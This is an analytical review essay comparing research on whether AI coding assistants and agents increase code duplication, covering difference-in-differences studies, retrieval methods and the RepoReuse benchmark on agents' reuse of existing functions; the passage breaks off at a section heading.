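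A simple before-and-after comparison would include the effects of anything else that changed in those months, which was a weakness of GitClear's yearly trends. He and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences. For example, if the share of duplicated lines rose from 6% to 7% in projects that adopted Cursor, and from 6% to 6.5% in similar projects that didn't, this method would subtract the second change from the first, leaving half a percentage point as the estimated effect of Cursor. The method assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way if nobody had adopted the tool. He and colleagues selected 1,380 comparison repositories that matched the adopters in programming language, age and recent activity, and found no significant differences in trend before adoption.

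They measured duplication each month with SonarQube, a widely used program for analysing code. It usually counts a block as duplicated only if at least 10 consecutive statements or 100 tokens match. These are the estimated effects of adopting Cursor:

| Outcome | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | No |
| Warnings from SonarQube | +30.3% | Yes |
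| Code complexity | +41.6% | Yes |

The changes are relative, so a project with 6% duplicate lines would have risen to about 6.4%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2% to a rise of 17%, which is consistent with a modest increase but rules out anything close to a doubling. He and colleagues add that duplication may have risen modestly in projects that used Cursor heavily.

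Commentary on the study has tended to overlook this result. Bowley, in *AI Is still making code worse*, presents the study as evidence that the decline GitClear reported continued into 2025. He lists duplication among the study's measures, then gives the results for warnings and complexity without mentioning that the effect on duplication was not significant. His reading is reasonable for complexity, but the study gives little support to the claim that AI made projects more repetitive.

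In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, three of the same researchers, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), repeated the analysis for agents that open their own pull requests, such as Codex, Devin and Claude Code. The share of duplicated lines rose by 7.9% in 401 projects where agents were the first visible AI tool and fell by 0.9% in 117 projects that had already used an AI code editor. Neither change was significant. The researchers call the effects on duplication "small and inconsistent" and think the greater risk is complexity, which rose by 35% in the first group and 43% in the second.

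A result that is not statistically significant can still reflect a real effect, and two of the three estimates are positive and almost equal. An average of all three, weighted by precision, gives a rise of about 5%, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 11%. The calculation is rough because the two studies may share some repositories, but a small increase in copied blocks seems a better guess than none.

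The comparison projects could also contain AI-written code, since He and colleagues point out that many developers use Copilot or ChatGPT without leaving any trace in the repository. Their estimate therefore measures the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice, which already included some AI. If older tools had also made code more repetitive, the estimate would leave out that part of the increase.

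### The same projects in 2021, 2024 and 2026

Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?*, followed projects for longer and included more recent agents. They chose 25 Java and 25 Python projects at random from 912 that were well established, had remained active, and showed signs of agent use by 2026. Half of the 50 projects began before mid-April 2015. The researchers analysed each project as it was in 2021, before ChatGPT, and again in 2024 and 2026. SonarQube found these shares of duplicated lines in the median project:

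| Language | 2021 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 6.40% | 6.25% | 6.35% |
| Python | 3.35% | 4.30% | 3.55% |

None of the changes was statistically significant. Other measures of quality were mostly stable too, and the number of "code smells" (patterns that often indicate poor design) per function fell by 7% between 2021 and 2026.

These shares describe the whole codebase, and most of a mature project's code is old. The median Java project grew by 6.1% a year between 2024 and 2026, or a little under 13% in two years. If the added code had contained twice as much duplication as the rest, the overall share would have risen only from 6.25% to about 6.9%. With 25 projects per language and large differences between them, an increase of that size would be easy to miss. Marchezan and colleagues warn against treating a lack of statistical significance as proof that nothing changed.

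Their second analysis covers the functions that each project had added since the previous snapshot. They paired each function with the 20 most similar ones they could find, and scored the pairs with two embedding models and a measure of syntactic similarity. If AI were making code more repetitive, the scores should have risen. In Java, one embedding model and the syntax measure showed significantly lower similarity in 2024 and 2026 than in 2021. The other embedding model showed no significant change, and neither did any of the three measures in Python.

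The comparison with 2021 isn't quite fair, however, because the 2021 group is much larger. It contains all the functions written up to that point, about a million across the 50 projects, while the later groups contain about 100,000 and 90,000. A function is more likely to have close matches in a larger group, so the 2021 scores would be higher even if nobody had changed how they wrote code. Marchezan and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

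The comparison between 2024 and 2026 avoids most of the problem because those groups are similar in size. Java showed no significant change between them. In Python, similarity of syntax increased by what Marchezan and colleagues classify as a large effect, but the increase narrowly missed statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.063). This is weak evidence that repetition increased in the period when agents arrived, and it is easy to overlook because the headline result is a decrease.

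This analysis also wouldn't detect the phone duplicate. If `normalize_phone` dated from 2020 and `clean_phone_number` from 2026, the two functions would be in different groups, so Marchezan and colleagues would not have compared them.

Two examples that Marchezan and colleagues picked by hand show what the scores represent. In the 2021 version of doccano, a text-labelling tool, developers had written almost the same deletion function in one file for labels and another for comments. A later snapshot of a Microsoft sample project contained two versions of `get_workspace_id`, one in the main source code and one among the tests. Both pairs scored 0.8 for similarity of meaning and 0.8 for similarity of syntax. Marchezan and colleagues can't tell whether an agent wrote the second pair, but the first shows that developers were already rewriting logic they had before ChatGPT was released.

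### Which findings conflict?

The five studies differ in nearly every choice that could affect the answer:

| Study | What counts as repetition | Code studied | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Similar functions | Agents' pull requests to one project | People's pull requests to the same project | More in agents' code |
| Mao and colleagues | Copied text | Code credited to AI, mostly chatbots | Earlier human code in the same projects | Less in AI code |
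| He and colleagues | Copied blocks | Projects that adopted Cursor | Similar projects without Cursor | No clear change |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Copied blocks | Projects that adopted agents | Similar projects without agents | No clear change |
| Marchezan and colleagues | Copied blocks and similar functions | Projects with signs of agent use | The same projects in 2021 | No clear change in blocks; less similarity in Java |

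The findings of Huang and colleagues and Mao and colleagues contrast most sharply, but they are compatible. A developer who needs a second report page might once have copied the file for the first one and edited it, leaving long stretches of identical text that jscpd is good at finding. If the developer asks a language model instead, it may write different code that does much the same job. Copied text would then fall while functional repetition stayed the same or rose. This fits Huang and colleagues' expectation that models produce mostly Type 4 clones. This explanation remains a hypothesis. Marchezan and colleagues measured both copied blocks and similar functions in the same projects, but they had no labels showing which functions AI wrote.

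The kind of tool probably matters too. Chatbots may cause more duplication than agents because they usually can't see the project, but a person decides what to ask the chatbot for and where to put the answer, and that person may already know about an existing helper function. An agent can search the project, but often nobody familiar with the code is involved until review. The two studies therefore differ both in what the model could see and in how much a person filtered the code.

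The crewAI result is also compatible with the lack of clear change across whole projects. SonarQube would usually ignore a five-line function like `clean_phone_number` because it is too short, and it could miss a longer one whose text differed enough from the original. So an agent could rewrite many helpers without changing the share of duplicated lines. Mixed authorship would also hide part of any effect. If agents' functions scored 1.87 times as high as people's everywhere, as they did on average in crewAI, and agents wrote a quarter of all new functions, the average score for new functions would rise by only 22%.

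These studies are harder to reconcile with the idea that AI has multiplied copied code, which is how many people read GitClear's figures. Old code could hide such an increase in the projects that Marchezan and colleagues chose, but much less easily in the projects that adopted Cursor. Half of the Cursor projects were less than about a year and a half old when He and colleagues collected their data, and adopting Cursor brought a surge of new code. If that new code had contained several times as much copied text as before, the share of duplicated lines should have risen by much more than 7%. Cursor's effect on longer copied blocks therefore seems to have been small. GitClear counts shorter blocks, so both sets of figures could still be correct.

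A milder conflict remains between the Cursor study and Mao and colleagues. If AI-generated code contains about half as much copied text as human code, projects that add a lot of it should become less repetitive. He and colleagues' best estimate is a small increase, although their interval includes a fall of up to 2%. Most likely, Mao and colleagues' figure is too favourable to AI to represent AI-written code in general, because it covers only code that a developer selected and openly credited, and because their method may have missed copies of the surrounding human code. Their human samples also came from mature projects before AI arrived, and those projects may have been unusually repetitive. More than a quarter of the sampled lines were duplicated, compared with 6.4% for Java and 3.35% for Python in Marchezan and colleagues' median projects in 2021, as measured by SonarQube.

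## How does a coding tool find out what a codebase already contains?

A coding tool may duplicate code because it never found the original. Its model may have learned popular open-source libraries in training, but it can't have learned a private company's `utils/phone.py`. It can call that file's `normalize_phone` function only if the name appears in the text it receives while it works. Otherwise, writing a new function is reasonable, and a good programmer who had seen only the same text would probably do so too.

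On this view, the problem is retrieval, the process of finding relevant code and adding it to the model's input. Completion tools, ranked search and agents retrieve code differently, and each can miss the phone helper for different reasons.

### Completion: the helper is in a closed file

Suppose a programmer has `signup/forms.py` open and types `def clean_phone_number(value):`. As with the later version of Copilot, the model receives the code around the cursor and snippets from other open files, cut to a fixed length. It can't request more, so if `utils/phone.py` is closed, the model can only fill in the body of the new function.

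Completion tools also have little time to look further. *Better Call Grep* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers find delays of more than two seconds unacceptable. On a repository of about 82,000 lines, a standard similarity search took three seconds, while a plain text search took 0.4 seconds.

They also measured how much the missing files matter, using the Python tasks in CrossCodeEval, a 2023 benchmark that excludes anything a model could complete from the open file alone. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced exactly the right code in 15.6% of tasks when it saw only that file, 25.0% when it was also given the most similar snippets from the rest of the repository, and 38.6% when it first wrote its own text searches.

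Those tasks are easier than finding the phone helper, because the unfinished code usually contains a name to look up. In one example, the programmer is partway through a call on `self.deck`, so a search for `Deck` finds the class. About 96% of the searches Wang and colleagues sampled used the name of a class, method or variable. Nothing in the signup form, however, refers to `normalize_phone`, and the programmer may not know it exists.

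CrossCodeEval and RepoBench, both from 2023, were built when these models were mainly used for code completion. SWE-bench, which then became the usual test for agents, gives an agent a real GitHub issue, such as a bug report, and runs tests on the result. A pass or fail doesn't show whether the agent found the relevant code, so in 2026 several groups built benchmarks for search. In *Agent Retrieval Bench*, Qin and Xie (2026) describe the difference between RepoBench and their own benchmark as a shift from using context to finding it.

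### Ranked retrieval: the helper comes fifteenth

A ranked retrieval tool cuts the repository into pieces, often one per function. It scores each piece by its similarity to the request and gives the model the highest-scoring ones, perhaps ten. To measure similarity, some tools count shared words, giving rare words more weight. Others compare embeddings, the vectors that Huang and colleagues used to measure redundancy.

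Take the request "Add a signup form that stores each customer's phone number in a standard format", and some invented competitors for the helper:

| Piece of the repository | Words it shares with the request |
|---|---|
| `CustomerForm`, a form for the support team | customer, form, phone, number |
| A help page on exporting customer data | customer, standard, format |
| `format_order_number` | format, number |
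| `normalize_phone` | phone |

In a real repository, dozens of pieces of code might score higher than the helper. Embeddings don't depend on exact words, but the request's vector has to represent signing up, forms and storage as well as phone numbers. A helper typically does one small part of a task, so a description of the whole task may not resemble it much. A request for just "a signup form" wouldn't mention phones at all.

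Real cases look similar. In the `self.deck` example, a retrieval tool called GraphCoder ranked unrelated logging code first and the `Deck` class ninth, with part of the class cut off. *SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Python library scikit-learn, where a bug report named the faulty function in its title. One word-based ranker put four passages from templates and contribution guidelines ahead of that function. Another word-based ranker and a simple embedding tool didn't return the function's file.

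The best embedding model that Qin and Xie tested did better, putting 36% of the needed files in its top five results and 70% in its top twenty. A tool could pass all twenty files to the coding model, but the median needed file had 515 lines, and the relevant part was typically about 27 lines long. A ranker also returns its closest matches even when the repository contains nothing suitable. Qin and Xie tried using a minimum score to recognise such cases, but it didn't help with 50 real issues whose solution lay outside the repository. So a low score for `normalize_phone` wouldn't reliably show whether the company had a phone helper.

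### Agents: the helper has another name

An agent can look for the helper on its own. It might list the top-level folders and see `signup/` and `utils/`. It then searches for a string, usually with grep, a command-line program that returns matching lines with their file names. It opens the files that look useful, perhaps searches again, and starts writing code.

Because grep matches characters and not meanings, the model has to guess a string that the helper contains:

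| Search | Does it find `normalize_phone`? |
|---|---|
| `phone_number` | No |
| `format_phone` | No |
| `def .*phone` | Yes |
| `phone` | Yes, along with every other line that mentions a phone |

An agent has a fair chance of finding the helper here, since `phone` is an obvious search term. But suppose the helper's author had called it `to_e164`, after the international standard for phone numbers, and put it in `utils/contact.py`. The word "phone" would appear nowhere in the function or its file name. The agent might still find a call such as `to_e164(customer.phone)` and follow it to the definition. However, *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) lists stopping at the call, without reaching the function's definition, among the typical failures of agents that use grep.

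Searching by meaning could solve the vocabulary problem. In Cursor's example, asking where a program handles authentication turns up `middleware/session.ts`, a file that never contains the word. *Improving agent with semantic search* (Jain, 2025) reports that adding this kind of search to grep made Cursor's agent 12.5% more accurate, on average, at answering questions about codebases. The effect on everyday work was much smaller. In a trial with users, the share of the agent's code that stayed in the codebase rose by 0.3%, or by 2.6% in codebases of at least 1,000 files. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports that its agent finished tasks in 2% less time, with no change in quality.

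These are the vendors' own results, and neither company reports the effect on duplication. Jain also points out that many requests need no search. Still, if poor search terms were a large obstacle in ordinary work, the improvement would probably be bigger.

Semantic search can also be worse than grep at finding individual functions, so an agent may find the right file but miss the helper it needs. Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Small Agents with Semantic Search*, trained small models to find the code that developers had changed to resolve an issue. They scored each answer out of 100, with penalties for both missing and unnecessary items. After training, one model scored 67 for choosing files with semantic search and 64 with grep. For choosing functions, it scored 10 with semantic search and 25 with grep.

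### Would a larger context window help?

A larger context window would let a completion tool include more files. It would also help ranked retrieval, since a tool that passes on fifty pieces of code instead of ten will include a helper ranked fifteenth. It wouldn't help an agent that searches for `phone_number` when the helper is called `normalize_phone`, because the search won't return it.

An agent wouldn't need to search if its context window could hold the whole repository. The repositories that Zhang and colleagues used averaged about 180,000 lines, not counting tests, and the largest had 1.4 million. At roughly ten tokens per line, the average repository would take about 1.8 million tokens and the largest about 14 million. Small projects may already fit, but many companies' codebases won't.

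Agents also seem to leave most of their existing context windows empty. *ContextBench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,136 issues, records what agents opened as they worked. Multiplying the average number of retrieval steps by the average lines per step gives about 200 lines per issue for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 700 for GPT-5, far less than either model could have taken in. They had presumably read enough to attempt a solution, and a larger window would not have given them a reason to keep looking.

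### How much of the relevant code do agents find?

Zhang and colleagues tested search separately from writing code. They collected 848 issues from 203 repositories, each of which agents had solved at least twice. For each issue, they took the lines that all the successful agents had read, added a few others that seemed essential and checked the result by hand. They then asked various tools for the five passages most relevant to the issue:

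| Tool | Relevant files found | Relevant lines found |
|---|---|---|
| Five general coding agents | 64–68% | 14–19% |
| CoSIL, a specialised search agent | 54% | 79% |
| One-shot retrieval by words or simple embeddings | 8–14% | 2–5% |

The agents' low share of lines understates how well they found relevant code. That code averaged 1,578 lines per issue, so an agent that names five short passages can't cover much of it, even if it has found the right places. CoSIL may have covered so many lines in the scikit-learn case because it named whole files. The share of files is more informative, and agents missed about a third of the files they needed.

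*ContextBench* avoids the five-passage limit by counting everything an agent opened. Its targets are also better, since experienced developers marked the code needed for each issue. Depending on the model, agents opened 59% to 72% of the relevant files and 31% to 61% of the relevant lines. More elaborate search tools did not consistently beat a simple agent that used shell commands. Qin and Xie looked at tasks where the needed file is less obvious, such as finding the code responsible for a failed test. In 27% to 35% of these tasks, agents opened none of the needed files.

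Agents do much better when they only need to find the main file. In *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?*, OpenAI's agent Codex, using grep, ranked the right file first 91% of the time. This can be consistent with the lower figures, because a bug report usually contains more clues to where the fault is than to the other code a fix depends on, such as helpers.

Agents may also find less in private repositories than in these benchmarks, which use well-known public projects. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised such projects by renaming and reordering their code, rewriting parts of it and rewording the issues, without changing what the programs did. Agents then solved between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points fewer issues. They also took more actions, and more than 80% of the extra ones went on exploring the repository. When the issues were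 newer than the models, the disguise didn't reduce success but still made the agents do more work. Agents therefore seem to find some code by remembering the project, which wouldn't help them in a company's private repository.

These figures may not hold for reuse, where agents could easily find less than two thirds of the helpers they ought to use. An agent that never finds the cause of a bug will probably fail its tests, so it has a reason to keep searching, but one that never finds `normalize_phone` can write five lines and pass. Zhang and colleagues also built their targets mainly from code that successful agents had read, so a helper that all of those agents overlooked probably wouldn't count as missed.

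### What should happen if retrieval is the cause?

If agents duplicate code because they didn't find the original, showing them the original should lead them to reuse it. An agent that receives the source of `normalize_phone` with the request should import it instead of writing `clean_phone_number`. In ordinary work, agents should nearly always call the suitable helpers they have opened and duplicate mainly those they haven't. It shouldn't matter whether an agent used the wrong search term or never searched, because in both cases it lacked the same information.

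Research on bug fixing offers some support for this. Zhang and colleagues showed an agent only a chosen share of the relevant code in a repository, then asked it to fix a bug. On the easier bugs, success stayed low when the agent could see half of the relevant code and rose sharply when it could see three quarters. Including unrelated code did much less harm than leaving out relevant code. On the harder bugs, showing more of the relevant code made little difference.

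But an agent often can't fix a bug without the relevant code, whereas it can always write another phone function. *ContextBench* also gives a reason for doubt, because all four models opened some relevant code that they then left out when they stated what their solution depended on. An agent may read code only to understand it, though, so leaving it out isn't the same as refusing to reuse a function. Ma and colleagues tested the prediction more directly by giving agents the full source of functions they had written earlier and counting how many their new code called.

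## When the needed function exists, do agents find it, and do they use it?

Agents overlook many functions they should call, but they also write their own versions of functions they have just read. The best evidence comes from RepoReuse, a benchmark that Ma and colleagues published in September 2026. Across 3,000 programming tasks, agents opened nearly all of the relevant functions they had written on earlier tasks, but their new code called only about three quarters of them, a gap that better search could not have closed. With functions that came with the repository, agents failed to find some and failed to use others they had found, and the balance between these problems changed as the work went on.

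### Five tasks in a row

RepoReuse has 75 chains of five tasks, each set in one of five established Python libraries, such as seaborn, which draws statistical charts. On each task, or turn, the agent must add a file containing three new functions, and about eleven hidden tests then check whether they work. The file stays in the repository for the rest of the chain even if it fails the tests, so the agent builds on its own earlier code, including its mistakes. But each turn is a new session with no memory of the earlier ones, much as when a developer starts a new conversation for every feature.

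OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol wrote the tasks. It traced the calls between functions in each library and picked out small groups of related functions. For each group, it wrote a task that could build on those functions and a reference solution that calls them. Ma and colleagues treat the existing functions that this solution calls as targets, meaning functions the agent should reuse. From the second turn onwards, each turn has an average of 1.9 targets from the original repository and 2.4 that the agent wrote earlier in the chain.

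The task description never names the targets from the original repository, which an agent could otherwise find with a single text search. It describes what the new functions should do, and the agent has to work out that the library already does part of the job. The tasks also depend on conventions that a function's name and arguments don't reveal, such as the order in which the function stores coefficients or how the phone helper treats extensions.

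Agents get more help with their own earlier functions. The description lists each function's module, arguments, return value and behaviour, and encourages reuse. Every prompt also contains a general instruction to find and reuse existing modules where that makes sense. The benchmark therefore measures how well agents reuse code when asked to, and agents without such instructions might do worse.

To block obvious shortcuts, Ma and colleagues deleted the Git history, which would have shown later changes, and the library's own tests, which often show how its internal functions behave. They then ran four models, GPT‑5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3, in two harnesses. One harness, mini-SWE-agent, lets the model only run shell commands. The other, OpenCode, has separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. Each of the eight combinations ran through all 375 turns.

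### Finding, using and rewriting

Recall is the share of a turn's targets that the agent read during that turn, and opening a single line of a function's body counts as reading it. The reuse rate is the share of targets that the agent's new code calls directly:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{targets the agent read}}{\text{all targets}} \qquad \text{reuse rate} = \frac{\text{targets the new code calls}}{\text{all targets}}$$

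Ma and colleagues calculate both rates separately for repository functions and for the agent's own. They illustrate them with a turn in which the agent reuses one repository function and one of its own, and rewrites two other targets. Every test passes, and both reuse rates are one half. At the company with the phone helper, such a turn might look like this if the task were to import customers from a spreadsheet:

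| Target | Who wrote it? | Did the agent read it? | Does the new code call it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `save_contact` | The company | Yes | Yes |
| `normalize_phone` | The company | No | No |
| `parse_row` | The agent, in turn 1 | Yes | Yes |
| `find_customer` | The agent, in turn 2 | Yes | No |

Recall is 1/2 for the company's functions and 2/2 for the agent's own. The gap for `normalize_phone` is exploration-side because the agent never opened it, while the gap for `find_customer` is execution-side because the agent opened it. The tests would give the same result if the new code made all four calls.

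An agent that doesn't call a function hasn't necessarily duplicated it, because it may have found another way to do the job. Ma and colleagues therefore test for reimplementation separately. They count new code as a reimplementation if it doesn't call the target function but does call at least 80% of the functions the target calls, excluding Python's built-ins. The test covers only targets that call at least three non-built-in functions.

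An agent can reuse small functions and still duplicate the larger one that combines them. Suppose the company has a function `register_customer`, which calls `normalize_phone`, `check_email`, `save_contact`, `log_signup` and `send_welcome`. If the agent's code makes four of those five calls itself and never calls `register_customer`, it has reimplemented that function while reusing four smaller ones.

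### What changed over five turns

These are averages over the eight combinations of model and harness. "Start" means turn 1, except for the agents' own functions, which exist only from turn 2.

| | Start | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Repository functions that agents read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Repository functions that agents called | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Own earlier functions that agents called | 83.9% | 69.1% |
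| Chains with at least one reimplementation so far | 13.8% | 50.8% |

The third row is the hardest to explain by poor search. In every combination, the agent read at least 98.9% of its own earlier functions, which is unsurprising because the task description gives their location. Seeing one line of a function is a weak test of reading it, but the files were usually small, so an agent that opened one probably saw most of the function. Agents still called these functions less and less often as the chain went on.

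Some of the decline may come from the growing list of earlier functions, which goes from three to twelve by turn 5 and makes the right one harder to pick. The later tasks also differ from the earlier ones, and the functions they are meant to reuse may be less natural choices.

One seaborn chain shows an execution-side gap. On turn 4, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote `center_within_groups`, which subtracts each group's average from the numbers in that group. The turn-5 task required summaries of numbers centred in the same way, and its description listed `center_within_groups`. The agent read the function's full source but never imported it. Instead, it rewrote the key line, `centered = numeric - numeric.mean()`, as `offsets = usable - usable.mean()`. Its new file passed all ten tests but had 262 lines, compared with 68 for the reference solution, which called `center_within_groups`.

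The agent may have chosen not to reuse the turn-4 function because it returns plain tuples, which the new code would have had to unpack before averaging anything. But the shorter reference solution shows that this was manageable.

The share of repository functions that agents read fell by 48 percentage points between turn 1 and turn 5, while the share they called fell by only 3. Ma and colleagues attribute the decline in reuse to the decline in reading, but GPT‑5.6 Terra in mini-SWE-agent called slightly more of these functions on turn 5 (64.3%) than on turn 1 (61.7%), even though it read fewer than half as many.

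Agents seem to have learned about these functions from calls in their own earlier code. If `signup/forms.py` already contains `normalize_phone(form["phone"])`, the next session can copy that line without opening the helper. This is a sensible shortcut, and one correct call can lead to more. Agents may also have picked up some names and arguments from search results.

The rise in reimplementation looks more dramatic than it is. The measure is cumulative, so once a chain has a reimplementation it stays in the count. If every chain had a 13.8% chance of gaining one on each turn, the share after five turns would be

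$$1 - (1 - 0.138)^5 \approx 52\%$$

The actual figure was 50.8%, so a steady rate of reimplementation is enough to explain why half the chains contained one by the end, without the agents getting worse at avoiding it. Even a steady rate is a problem for a codebase that lasts longer than five tasks.

Pass rates barely changed over the same five turns. Across the combinations, every test passed in 28% to 72% of turns. The models that reused more code also tended to pass more tests. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash did best on both, and Qwen3.7-plus did worst or nearly worst. Reuse may have helped, because an agent that calls an existing function automatically follows its hidden conventions. But a more capable model might also do better at both, and it is hard to tell with only four models.

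### How many of the missed functions had agents read?

Recall and the reuse rate are separate totals, so they don't directly show how many functions an agent read but didn't call. They do set a minimum. Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode read 77.4% of the repository functions on turn 1 and called 54.4%. Even if it had read every function it called, another 23.0% were functions that it read and didn't call. On turn 5 it read 15.8% and called 50.8%, so it must have called at least 35.0% without reading them. If an agent reads a share $r$ of the targets and calls a share $u$, then

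$$\text{read but not called} \ge r - u \qquad \text{called but not read} \ge u - r$$

By the same figures, Qwen3.7-plus failed to call 45.6% of the repository functions on turn 1. It had read at least 23.0% of the functions without calling them, so at least half of its misses were execution-side gaps. On turn 5 it failed to call 49.2% of the functions but had read only 15.8% in total, so at least two thirds of those misses were exploration-side gaps.

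Repeating the turn-1 calculation for the other combinations shows that in seven of the eight, agents had read at least half of the repository functions they failed to call. At turn 5, exploration-side gaps were the larger problem for Qwen3.7-plus in both harnesses, but the figures don't establish which problem was larger for the other three models.

Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode read 99.7% of the agents' own functions but called 67.8%. It had read nearly every function it failed to call, so a retrieval problem can't explain those misses.

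Research on bug fixing has found a similar division. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared what agents opened and edited with the functions that the correct fix changes. They tested five of the more capable models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of issues from Python projects. In 60% to 69% of the failures, the agent had edited at least half of the right functions. In five cases, it had written exactly the correct fix and later undone it.

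That pattern depends on the repositories. On a second benchmark, which covers four programming languages, between 58% and 68% of the failures by the same five models in one of those harnesses came from not opening enough of the right files or functions. Bug fixing is also an imperfect comparison for code reuse. An agent that edits the right function and gets it wrong has probably reached the limit of its ability, whereas importing a function it has just read should be much easier.

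*ContextBench* comes closer to measuring unused code. Its measure of the relevant code that agents opened but then left out was 0.18 for GPT‑5 and 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 for Devstral 2. Models therefore seem to differ a good deal in how much they use of the relevant code they find.

### Does showing agents the source code help?

Ma and colleagues ran all 75 chains with Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode under three conditions that differed only in what the prompt included about earlier turns: nothing, the usual list of interfaces (each function's module, arguments, return value and behaviour), or the complete source code of every file the agent had submitted. The files were in the repository in all three conditions.

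| Information about earlier turns | Own functions called, turns 2 to 5 | Repository functions read, turn 5 | Repository functions called, turn 5 | Chains with a reimplementation by turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 46.5% | 61.4% | 89.3% |
| List of interfaces | 67.8% | 15.8% | 50.8% | 69.3% |
| Full source code | 29.2% | 20.6% | 50.1% | 94.7% |

Giving the agent the source code did not change how often it reused its own functions, but giving it the list more than doubled the rate. The gap appeared at the first opportunity, on turn 2, when the agent called 82.9% of the targets with the list and 29.6% with the source code.

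Chance alone can shift these results by a few points. The three conditions are identical on turn 1, because there are no earlier turns to describe, yet the share of repository functions that the agent called ranged from 53.4% to 56.4%, and the number of chains with a reimplementation ranged from 13 to 17. Similarly, in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, Sam-Bodden (2026) ran 70 bug-fixing tasks twice with identical prompts and the model's randomness setting at zero, and six had a different outcome the second time. So the difference between 30.0% and 29.2% is small enough to be chance, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap of nearly 40 points.

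A lack of information can't explain it either, because source code usually contains much more about a function's behaviour than a summary does. When Sam-Bodden asked a model 45 questions about how 15 Python classes behave, it answered 27 correctly from the source code and 6 from the signatures and documentation. The interface list in RepoReuse was more detailed than those signatures and documentation, but an agent with the full source still had at least as much information.

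### A pointer or an instruction?

Agents may need a short pointer to existing functions and be distracted by full source code, but the wording of the prompts could also explain the result. Ma and colleagues note that the list came with encouragement to reuse the functions, and the source code didn't. The introduction to the list also described the modules as already in the repository, while the introduction to the source code gave the file paths and described the files only as ones the agent had submitted in earlier rounds. An agent could have taken them for background reading.

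Two more conditions would separate the pointer from the instruction:

| | With encouragement to reuse | Without encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| List of interfaces | 67.8% | Not tested |
| Full source code | Not tested | 29.2% |

If only the short list matters, the rate for the list without encouragement should stay near 68%, and the rate for source code with encouragement should stay near 29%. If only the encouragement matters, the first rate should fall towards 29% and the second should rise towards 68%. Results in between would mean that both contribute. All four versions should also state that the modules are still in the repository, because a difference there could affect the result too.

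An older study, *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* (Le Hai, Nguyen and Bui, 2024), hints at an answer. It gave models 355 Python functions to write and put the code each function depended on in the prompt, so the models didn't have to search for it. It then measured the share of those dependencies whose names appeared in the model's answer, a forerunner of the reuse rate. The best result was 81%, from GPT‑4o, and some models rewrote functions that were in the prompt, so the problem predates agents.

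Le Hai and colleagues also varied how much of each dependency they included. In their main comparison, they tested 13 models both with the full code and with bare signatures. The switch changed each model's rate by less than nine points, sometimes up and sometimes down. They gave the other five models, including the best performer, only the full code. The wording of the prompt could matter more. GPT‑4o mini's rate was 75% when the prompt ended with the unfinished function and 53% when it included an instruction to solve the problem. For some smaller models, the instruction raised the rate.

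If Qwen3.7-plus behaves the same way, the choice between a list and full source code can't account for a gap of nearly 40 points, and the encouragement or the wording around it probably caused much of it. This is only a tentative guess, because those models were older and wrote one function at a time from short prompts, whereas RepoReuse's source condition included up to four complete files. All three conditions also included the general instruction to reuse existing modules, which is some evidence against a simple effect of encouragement. Encouragement may need to mention particular modules to have much effect.

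The list also had a drawback, which is that the agent apparently relied on it and explored less of the repository. Without any notes, the agent opened 27.7 files per turn, about twice as many as with the list. By turn 5, it was also reading nearly three times as large a share of the repository's functions and calling about ten percentage points more of them. A team that lists its main helpers in a guidance file might see the same effect, with agents calling the listed helpers more often and missing more of the others. Results from one model aren't enough to be sure, but this would be easy to check.

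### Were the targets the right ones?

All these rates assume that the agent should have called whatever the reference solution called. Each task has one reference solution, which GPT‑5.6 Sol wrote under instructions to make real use of the functions it had collected, so some of those calls may be a little forced. A good programmer might solve the same task with different existing functions, and without results from human programmers it is hard to know what a good reuse rate would be.

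*ContextBench* provides some evidence that relying on a single solution is reasonable. For 82 issues with two working fixes, annotators traced the existing code that each fix depended on. The two sets of code had an average similarity of 0.95 out of 1. But a bug usually has to be fixed in a particular place, while an agent that writes three new functions has much more freedom.

RepoReuse can also fail to count reuse that happens through an indirect call. Suppose `save_contact` already calls `normalize_phone` on every number it receives. An agent that passes the raw number to `save_contact` has done what the company would want, but if the reference solution calls `normalize_phone` directly, RepoReuse counts a missed target. This could happen fairly often, because the benchmark deliberately chooses internal functions that a library's public functions call.

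Matching calls by name can also overcount reuse, because a call to an unrelated function with the same name as a target may be counted. Ma and colleagues exclude the most obvious case, in which the agent defines its own function under that name.

The test for reimplementation is even rougher. It would miss `clean_phone_number`, which does the helper's job without making the same calls. It may even have missed the seaborn example, because `center_within_groups` relies on seaborn's `GroupBy` class, which the turn 5 code printed by Ma and colleagues doesn't use. The test would also wrongly treat one function as a copy of another if both make the same calls for different purposes. The share of chains with a reimplementation is best read as a rough index of one kind of duplication.

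Agents may also have had good reasons to avoid their own earlier functions. Qwen3.7-plus failed at least one test in about 70% of its turns, so many of the files it later read contained mistakes. If an agent noticed that `find_customer` was faulty, it couldn't repair it, because the instructions forbade changes to existing files. It also couldn't add an option to a function that did almost what it needed, which a developer would often do in ordinary work. The agent had to work around the function or write another one.

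These problems make the absolute rates uncertain, but they don't explain the difference between conditions in the memory experiment, because the tasks and targets were the same in each. With the interface list, Qwen3.7-plus called 82.9% of its own functions on turn 2, so at least that many were usable. Unsuitable targets therefore can't account for the much lower rate of 29.6% with the source code in its prompt.

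### Would stronger models do better?

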